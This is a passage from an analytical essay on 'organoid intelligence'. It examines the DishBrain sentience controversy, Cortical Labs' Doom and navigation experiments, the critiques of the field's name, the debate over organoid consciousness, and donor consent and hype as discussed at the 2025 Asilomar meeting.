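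They objected that no established consensus supports using "intelligence" and "sentience" in this way, and considered the results too weak for such strong conclusions. They warned that overselling damages the credibility of science, and that talk of sentient cell cultures could mislead the public about what in nature is sentient and set off ethical debates "fueled by misunderstanding". They also listed earlier research that the introduction had left out. Kagan's team had described their work as the first to establish goal-directed behaviour in cultured neurons, but Scientific American noted that Steve Potter and his colleagues had reported learning and goal-directed behaviour in cultured rat neurons in 2008.

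The DishBrain team replied in the same issue. *Scientific communication and the semantics of sentience* (Kagan, Razi and colleagues, 2023) called the letter polemical and denied any intention to oversell. The team said they had chosen their words to be "deflationary", reducing grand terms to something measurable. In the mathematics of the free energy principle, "surprise" measures how improbable an event is and "beliefs" are probability distributions, so neither word implies a mind. They defined "sentience" in similarly measurable terms. They conceded that the citations were missing, which they attributed to lack of space, and agreed that definitions matter. They proposed that future papers include glossaries and that the field eventually settle on a shared vocabulary.

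The proposals are sensible, but the defence has problems. It notes that researchers have identified at least 71 definitions of intelligence and that its own usage fits many of them, which supports the critics' complaint that there was no consensus. It also reports that less than 9 percent of the response to the work was negative. This figure comes from software that classifies the tone of texts, so it doesn't measure whether the experts among the critics were right.

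The DishBrain team's claim that they took care not to oversell is also hard to reconcile with the original paper. They put "exhibit sentience" in the title, without quotation marks, and suggested in the introduction that a general form of their technology might arrive before artificial general intelligence. They may have oversold their work without intending to.

Only some of the letter's objections apply to Hartung's program. The objection about missing citations does not, since the OI paper describes earlier experiments in which cultured neurons carried out simple robotic tasks. The objection to "sentience" applies only slightly, because Smirnova and colleagues did not announce that organoids were sentient. They used the word in what they called its most basic sense, a response to sensory input, and admitted that this usage was debatable. The objection to "intelligence" applies more directly,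 because Hartung's group put that word in the name of the field.

The criticism of DishBrain's results matters most because Hartung offered the experiment as evidence that cultured cells can learn. If that evidence is weak, his case in 2023 was weaker, and it would have been even if Kagan's team had called their cells only "responsive".

### What happened to the word "sentient"

The dispute depends on two meanings of "sentient". The word ordinarily means able to feel things such as pain. In the DishBrain paper, it means "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. A thermostat that senses the temperature and adjusts its schedule to a household's habits would arguably meet that definition, though people don't generally think thermostats can feel. Kagan himself said in 2022 that the cells showed no signs of consciousness.

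Early coverage handled the word "sentient" with some care. The news agency AFP put it in quotation marks in the headline of its report, carried by Medical Xpress (2022). Tara Spires-Jones, a neuroscientist at the University of Edinburgh, told the Science Media Centre (2022) that the cells showed "circuit responses" that were simple but scientifically important. A writer for The NESS (2022), a skeptics' society's website, thought it a stretch to say that the cells played Pong, but found the word "sentience" in the paper's title far more misleading. Three years later, the Blog of the APA's *Navigating the Ethics and Ontology of Human Neuron Microchip Biocomputers* (2025), written for philosophers, still specified that the system had met "formal criteria" for sentience.

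Barnes (2026) visited Cortical Labs for The Spectator and quoted the technical definition of "sentient" correctly in *The disembodied brain cells playing video games*. He followed it with "Read that again: sentient" and still concluded that the researchers acknowledged having created something "in some sense, aware". He also wrote that the cells had needed about 20 minutes to "master the moves" of Pong, though after 20 minutes they were averaging roughly one hit per rally.

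Although one magazine article is not evidence of how most readers understand "sentient", it shows that printing a definition is not enough to prevent the kind of misunderstanding the critics correctly predicted. This weakens the case for the glossaries that Kagan and his coauthors proposed. Readers already have a strong sense of what the word means, and a technical definition in the next line does not erase it. "Responsive" would have described the same behaviour with much less risk of confusion.

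### Doom and the search for better settings

In the DishBrain paper, Kagan's team introduced the term "synthetic biological intelligence" (SBI) for goal-directed behaviour in engineered cultures. Cortical Labs does not call its work organoid intelligence (OI). *Starting a Synthetic Biological Intelligence Lab from Scratch* (2024), a tutorial that Kagan coauthored, classes OI as the branch of SBI that uses organoids. Under this classification, a success with a flat culture supports SBI, but it supports OI only if the method also works in organoids.

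The company now sells the CL1, a device that keeps about 800,000 neurons alive on a chip for up to six months. It also rents access to these devices online. Early in 2026 it released a video in which 200,000 human neurons played the 1993 shooting game Doom. More than 40 million people watched it, according to Barnes. The character wandered the corridors, fired its weapons and died often. Kagan compared the cells to a beginner who had never seen a computer.

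The neurons had a good deal of help from software. A conventional learning algorithm received the state of the game and chose which of eight channels to stimulate. The software then converted the neurons' activity in seven areas into seven possible actions, such as moving forward or attacking. Cognitive Wonderland points out that the algorithm might have learned to use the neurons like a faulty game controller. The developers answer that the reward kept improving after they stopped the algorithm from learning, which would suggest that the cells were changing usefully, but they give no figures.

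Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reported that the neurons and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone. That result would not establish that the neurons learned, because learning algorithms often do better with some randomness in their actions, which lets them discover new moves. A better test would replace the neurons with a random-number generator and keep everything else the same. Until someone publishes that comparison, the Doom video is weaker evidence of learning in neurons than the Pong experiment.

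The company's 2026 navigation study is much better evidence. In *Embodied Neurocomputation*, a collaboration with the Honda Research Institute Europe, Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026) had cultures steer a simulated agent towards food on a six-by-six grid. The cells received one signal when the smell of food was strongest ahead, another when it was strongest to the left, and a third when it was strongest to the right or behind. Their activity then made the agent go forward, turn left or turn right. The software that translated the signals stayed fixed during each trial, so any learning had to happen in the cells.

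Most of the work went into finding out how to stimulate the cells. The team tried 1,296 combinations of settings, such as the strength and rate of the pulses, on 26 cultures over more than 4,000 hours. They shortlisted 64 combinations and found that cultures consistently learned with 12 of them, fewer than 1 percent of the original number. The cells did best with five short sessions separated by two-minute rests, and their performance began to rise in the third session. When the team removed the cells or scrambled the link between their activity and the agent's movements, the improvement disappeared.

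With so many combinations, some would look good by chance. To guard against this, the researchers tested each combination on several cultures, and they report that the best settings also worked on cultures they had not used to find them. Their comparison of the best and worst 1 percent of settings is less convincing. Over time, the cells' choices matched the signals more closely with the best settings and less closely with the worst. Zhou and colleagues interpret the decline as a sign that those cells were also adapting, but in an unhelpful direction. But sorting noisy results by score can produce the same apparent improvement and decline. A new trial of only the 12 chosen settings would be a better test.

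The most quotable result is that the cultures beat a deep Q-network, a widely used learning program, by 18 percent in one long session and 25 percent over the five short ones. Both had only 150 steps to learn, far fewer than deep Q-networks normally need, and the task hardly calls for such a program. A player needs only three rules, one for each signal, and a very simple program that keeps a table of nine scores, one for each pairing of signal and action, would probably learn them quickly. The researchers left out such programs because they considered them too simple to capture complex learning. That is reasonable for studying learning, but anyone deciding whether to use neurons as a computer would want to see how the cultures compare with these simpler programs. The comparison also counts steps rather than time. With the best settings, a culture took roughly 15 to 30 minutes to complete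 150 steps, while software can complete them in a fraction of a second.

In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026), researchers used living neurons to tell handwritten digits apart, and accuracy fell as the task got harder. The best method was right up to 95.6 percent of the time with two digits, where guessing would give 50 percent, but only 50.6 percent with four, where guessing would give 25. Closed-loop feedback is central to both DishBrain and Hartung's plan, but in this experiment most methods did worse with it than without it, and it helped only when delivered in the right way.

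The navigation study may be useful to Hartung's program mainly for its method. Poor settings could partly explain DishBrain's modest score, and a systematic search for better ones might also improve the performance of organoids. But Zhou and colleagues ran the final stage of their search on monolayers. The 12 settings may not work for three-dimensional tissue, so Hartung's group would probably have to repeat much of the search.

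## Do the name and the talk of consciousness mislead?

In May 2025, Nestor and Wilson asked organoid researchers to stop using the term "organoid intelligence". They object that the name describes abilities the tissue doesn't have, and they fear the field will lose public trust when those abilities fail to appear. They still value organoids as models of disease and early brain development, and they accept that better engineering may remove some of today's limits.

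### The case against the name

Nestor and Wilson begin by arguing that organoids lack the organization of the human cortex. The cortex has layers, two-way connections with the thalamus (a relay station deep in the brain) and long fibres linking specialized regions, and it develops in a body that senses and acts. Researchers can fuse several organoids into an "assembloid" that models more than one brain region, but they point out that it still grows without the cues that guide a brain's development in an embryo.

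Hartung's group agrees with most of that description. Whether it rules out intelligence depends on how broadly the word is defined. It certainly rules out anything like human thought. But Smirnova and colleagues cite honeybees that learned to tell "same" from "different" after about a hundred examples, and bees have no cortex. A bee's brain is still precisely organized and connected to a working body, so the point about organization and senses holds, even if the human brain is too high a standard for comparison.

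Nestor and Wilson then accuse the field of a "category mistake", a term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's example, a visitor to a university sees the colleges, libraries and lecture halls, then asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. According to Nestor and Wilson, OI makes a similar error by treating organized electrical activity as sentience, which puts organoids in the same category as whole brains.

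The comparison is loose, because Ryle's visitor sees all the parts and fails to recognize the whole, while Nestor and Wilson complain that researchers see a few parts and claim to have the whole. The charge of a category mistake also fits badly with their argument from anatomy. If organoids fall short because they lack layers, connections and senses, then adding these might one day make them intelligent, but engineering could not correct a true category mistake. On the anatomical argument, anyone who calls organoids intelligent today is making a factual error. Ryle thought that calling people intelligent describes how they tend to act, which is closer to the behavioural definition of learning that Hartung's group uses than to anything in Nestor and Wilson's article.

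They also use "sentience" in two senses. In the introduction it means a meaningful response to stimuli, but in the conclusion they fault organoids for lacking "the capacity for subjective experience and sensation". Hartung's group claimed only the first, so the absence of the second does not refute their claim. Yet the slip also helps the critics' case, because a newspaper reader is unlikely to keep the word's meanings apart if two critics writing about it cannot.

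They are more careful about money. They write that researchers sometimes create new categories to win grants, then add that this may not be true of OI, though the public may suspect it. Their examples come from other fields, such as the enthusiasm for "neuroplasticity" in the 1990s that led to inflated claims for brain-training programs. There is better evidence in OI's own history. Hartung and his colleagues have themselves pointed out that the US government "instantly included" the concept in its national goals for biotechnology, and the National Science Foundation soon put the term in the title of a funding call. The label clearly caught on in government, but this does not show that anyone invented it for the money, and none of the call's first awards went to Johns Hopkins.

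Both sides have financial interests in organoids. By January 2024 Hartung had declared shares in AxoSim, which licenses his patent for producing organoids. He and Smirnova both consult for the company. Because the patent concerns the organoids themselves, he could profit from their use in drug testing even if nobody ever computed with one, which gives him a commercial reason to want organoids in the news. Nestor is chief scientific officer of Autica Bio, a Baltimore company that does organoid research. He and Wilson disclose this post but declare no conflicts of interest. Such a company would probably suffer if exaggerated claims led to strict new rules, so Nestor has a commercial reason to want the term "organoid intelligence" dropped.

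Nestor and Wilson's most practical concern is that the name will encourage regulators to treat every organoid as sentient, just in case. They cite Chile, which wrote "neurorights" into its constitution after speculation about mind-reading devices. They say this may hold back Chilean neuroscience, but name no project that it stopped. Greely gives a clearer example in Undark's *As Brain Organoid Science Grows More Complex, So Do the Questions* (2026). After the birth of Dolly, the cloned sheep, countries and states began banning human cloning long before anyone had cloned a human embryo.

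Lawmakers do sometimes act on speculation. But the news about Dolly was true and her name misled nobody, so dropping the term "organoid intelligence" would offer only limited protection. The rules for organoids are light so far. The International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many universities and journals follow, asks scientists only to report work on organoids in a dish and does not require a review, no matter how complex the organoids become.

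Some researchers have taken Nestor and Wilson's advice, though funding agencies have less reason to give up a memorable name. Harris, McGivern and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating neural organoids and AI*, cite Nestor and Wilson repeatedly and avoid "OI". They instead describe how each system combines organoids with software, which is clumsier but tells readers what the tissue is doing.

### What Hartung's group means by the words

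The group's main statements on terminology appeared before Nestor and Wilson's article, so they answer it only in part. In 2023, Smirnova and colleagues warned that words such as "intelligence" do not carry over directly to cell cultures, and explained that they used such words for the basic functions underlying the human abilities. A glossary on the last page of their paper defines sentience in OI as "basic responsiveness to sensory input", for example to light or heat, and "cognition-in-a-dish" as a basic ability to process an input and give a measurable, learned response.

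The glossary is less helpful on the word "intelligence". It defines intelligence as a human ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills, and organoid intelligence as an emerging field, but no entry explains what an organoid would have to do to count as intelligent. The entry on consciousness is more confusing. It defines consciousness in a hypothetical organoid as the state of being responsive to and "aware of" the environment. This differs from the definition of sentience only in the words "aware of", which the authors put in quotation marks. Yet they write elsewhere in the paper that it is important to distinguish the two.

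The best defence of the name is its analogy with "artificial intelligence". Smirnova and colleagues chose it to match that term, which computer scientists adopted in the 1950s for a goal they were far from reaching. Researchers can reasonably name a field after what they hope to achieve. But early computers did not contain human brain cells, and people who read that living human neurons are "intelligent" have more reason to imagine a conscious being.

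In January 2024, Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova set a much higher standard for intelligence in *Brain organoids and organoid intelligence from ethical, legal, and social points of view* than the glossary had implied. An organoid that merely turns inputs into outputs would not qualify. They wrote that true cognition probably requires decisions based on "causal mental models", meaning some internal representation of what causes what. By this standard, neither DishBrain nor the organoids that balanced a pole at UC Santa Cruz have shown intelligence. An organoid that repeated the Pong result would also fall short, though it would pass Hartung's own easier test for OI. The higher standard answers much of Nestor and Wilson's complaint, but it also means that the field has not yet produced an example of organoid intelligence.

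The same review handles "sentience" badly. Hartung and colleagues report that the DishBrain study found that neurons "can learn and exhibit sentience", without explaining that the study had redefined the word or mentioning the letter of protest that *Neuron* had published ten months earlier. They later write that moral status depends on "functional capacities like sentience". A reader who combined these statements would conclude that DishBrain's flat layer of cells deserves moral consideration. Hartung and colleagues plainly do not believe this, since they also write that organoids "clearly lack capacities for consciousness or cognition currently".

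Kagan, whose team introduced the disputed usage, has since backed away from it. Harris and colleagues quote him as telling *Nature* in 2025, "I wouldn't use the word sentient going forward." Hartung's group makes no similar concession about "intelligence" in the 2023 paper or the 2024 review.

### Could an organoid become conscious?

Nestor and Wilson think that speculation about organoid minds has gone too far. By contrast, Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids* that since 2020 many neuroscientists and philosophers have dismissed the possibility of conscious organoids with far more confidence than the evidence allows, perhaps because they fear restrictions on their research. The four authors, based at Zhejiang University in China and the University of Oxford, published the paper in the journal *Patterns* on 12 September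 2025.

They give three reasons for doubt. Nobody knows what consciousness is or which conditions produce it. Organoids already show some of the coordinated activity that scientists associate with it. The obstacles to larger, more mature organoids also look temporary. Gene activity in organoids can already match that of a fetal brain up to 24 weeks after conception. Between weeks 24 and 28, a fetus forms the connections between the thalamus and cortex that some scientists think it needs to feel pain.

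Wood and colleagues also see an inconsistency in the sceptics' position. Scientists justify organoid research by saying that organoids faithfully imitate the developing human brain, and a developing human brain becomes conscious. A heart organoid begins to beat once it is mature enough, without anyone teaching it to. They therefore put the burden of proof on the sceptics, who should explain why a brain organoid would reproduce other functions but never consciousness.

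This argument works well against the claim that organoids can never be conscious, but less well against the more common claim that they are not conscious now. One of the authors' main targets, an article by the neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik, is titled "Why brain organoids are not conscious yet". Faithful imitation is also a matter of degree. An organoid can reproduce how neurons form well enough to reveal the cause of a disease while reproducing little else about a brain, and one that matches a brain's gene activity may not match its anatomy.

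The theories of consciousness that Wood and colleagues cite do not settle whether organoids could be conscious. Integrated information theory measures how far a system's information forms a unified whole. On some readings, even very simple systems have a little consciousness, so the theory gives no special reason to worry about organoids. Global workspace theory holds that consciousness requires a brain to broadcast information widely across its networks. Organoids produce bursts of activity that spread across the tissue, but a burst in which everything fires at once may carry no particular information.

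Wood and colleagues limit their argument to organoids or assembloids with several brain regions, and they accept that even a mature network might be an "empty house", ready for experience but without any. Their summary wrongly states that organoids have already played Pong, confusing them with DishBrain's flat cultures.

Hartung and his coauthors disagree about whether organoids are already conscious. Alysson Muotri of the University of California, San Diego, a coauthor of the 2023 paper, is according to Undark among the few experts who believe that they may already be conscious "in their own way". Hartung, Morales Pantoja and Smirnova say that organoids are clearly not conscious.

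Harris and colleagues take a position between the two camps. They call the usual arguments against organoid consciousness "too simplistic", but think the question deserves low priority. Their table of risks lists contaminated cell lines, biased algorithms and breaches of data rights as problems that scientists have already observed in related fields, but it lists consciousness only as "possible", with no evidence for or against it. They also compare organoids with brain tissue that surgeons remove from patients. This tissue can be larger and better organized than any organoid and may have formed memories, yet hardly anyone thinks it is conscious. That doesn't prove it isn't, but people who worry about organoids should explain why they don't worry about this tissue.

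Sceptics of organoid consciousness stress that organoids have no senses, cannot act and get no response from the world. Hartung's program would weaken this argument if it succeeds, because it aims to give organoids input and output, for long periods and in larger pieces of tissue. Smirnova and colleagues acknowledged that concerns about pain and suffering "will mount" as this happens. They also expected to face what they call the Greely Dilemma, after the Stanford law professor. Scientists build models of the brain partly to avoid experiments that would be wrong on people, but the better the models become, the more the same objections apply to them.

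The training set-up could also help to answer the question. Hartung and colleagues cite a proposal by J. Lomax Boyd, another coauthor of the 2023 paper, and N. Lipshitz to study organoids as scientists study animals, by looking for behavioural signs such as agency and a tendency to evaluate things as good or bad. An organoid has behaviour to observe only when it controls something, and even then the results would be hard to interpret, because a conventional program can also steer towards a reward.

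### An ethicist at every meeting

In 2023 the group emphasised embedded ethics, its plan to have ethicists inside the research team. Smirnova and colleagues also admitted that the approach has no built-in way to find out what the public values. They proposed a loop in which scientists describe possible uses, ethicists analyse them, and members of the public, including groups with a special stake such as advocates for neurodiverse people, judge them.

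The public's role is not entirely clear. The authors write that the public's views will inform the research, but also that engagement is needed to "prevent adverse public reactions" and will maximize the field's impact. This may not reassure people who suspect that scientists are consulting them to secure their approval. Independence is also a difficulty, because Boyd, who works at the Johns Hopkins bioethics institute, is an author of the plan whose ethics he helps to examine. An ethicist outside the team would hear about problems later but would be freer to say that the work should stop.

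By May 2026, Hartung sounded less concerned. He told Spichak that the experiments were "so far away" from anything relevant to ethicists. In the same article, Spichak reports that an ethicist attends all of Hartung's laboratory meetings so that the team can discuss questions of privacy or consciousness before they become problems.

If Hartung was talking about consciousness, the two statements are compatible, because he had already written in 2024 that organoids lacked it, and inviting an ethicist early is prudent. If he meant ethics in general, his remark contradicts his group's own papers. In 2023 the group asked whether scientists must tell donors about health problems they discover in their cells, and whether donors keep any rights after donating. These questions arise as soon as a laboratory uses someone's cells, and they would matter just as much if organoids never learned anything.

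### Donors, hype and the Asilomar meeting

Consent was one of the main subjects when Pașca and Greely brought together nearly 70 scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates, editors and journalists at Asilomar in November 2025. Stanford Medicine's *Considering assembloids and organoids* records that the conference was supported by the Dana Foundation and Stanford's Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, where Pașca directs an organoid program. The attendee list does not include Hartung, Smirnova, Kagan or Muotri, so the participants discussed biocomputing without its best-known advocates.

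Brie Linkenhoker, who led the design of the conference, wrote the 2025 Asilomar Conference report from recordings and notes. Under the meeting's rules, she attributed no remarks to individuals, so readers cannot tell how many participants held a given view. In her summary of the biocomputing discussion, supporters hoped for computers that use less energy and for better models of neurological disease, while sceptics asked whether the work met a real need or was a technology in search of applications. Participants also wondered how to think about creating and destroying human neural tissue purely for computation, though she calls these questions largely theoretical because OI research is still "highly preliminary".

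The consent problem is more immediate. Many laboratories use stem-cell lines from donors who gave broad permission for research, sometimes without knowing that their cells might become brain tissue. Participants thought some donors who accept medical research might object to computing because they dislike the idea of human-machine hybrids or feel that it offends the dignity of human brain tissue. Others might worry that an organoid could keep their memories. The report calls such fears scientifically implausible but grants that they may still matter to donors.

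Greely told Undark that controversial uses need "something more than just a blanket consent". He also said that donors were not complaining in large numbers, and none of these sources shows how many would refuse. The surveys that Hartung and colleagues cite found general public support for organoid research aimed at reducing suffering from disease, along with concern about commercial use. That support may not extend to a company that rents out neurons for computing. Participants recognized that asking donors to approve each experiment would be unworkable, but biocomputing is different enough from medicine to deserve its own question on the consent form. Hartung and colleagues favour dynamic consent, which lets donors change their permissions as new uses appear.

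Participants blamed hype on researchers and university press offices as well as journalists. According to the report, researchers may oversell results to win funding or advance their careers, and press offices may stress dramatic possibilities over technical details. The launch of OI fits this account fairly well, except that the publisher, Frontiers, did the promotion instead of a university press office. Frontiers had also helped to fund the founding workshop, and it edited the manuscript before publishing it. Some participants wanted journals to check how abstracts and press releases describe findings. The editor-in-chief of *Neuron*, which had published the DishBrain paper with "sentience" in its title, was on the conference's panel about public communication.

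All of this comes from the report's summary of the discussion. The participants' joint conclusions were much narrower. They agreed on the need for continuous monitoring of the field, better communication between researchers and the public, and guidance broad enough to anticipate ethical problems. They also agreed that consent practices need continuing attention, but not on what those practices should be. They took no collective position on biocomputing or the term "organoid intelligence". The report recommends a two- to three-year process to draft guidelines, but the participants did not settle who should run or pay for a permanent system. Greely told Undark that most people seemed to want "something looking at this field", but that he saw no obvious consensus on what "looking at" meant.
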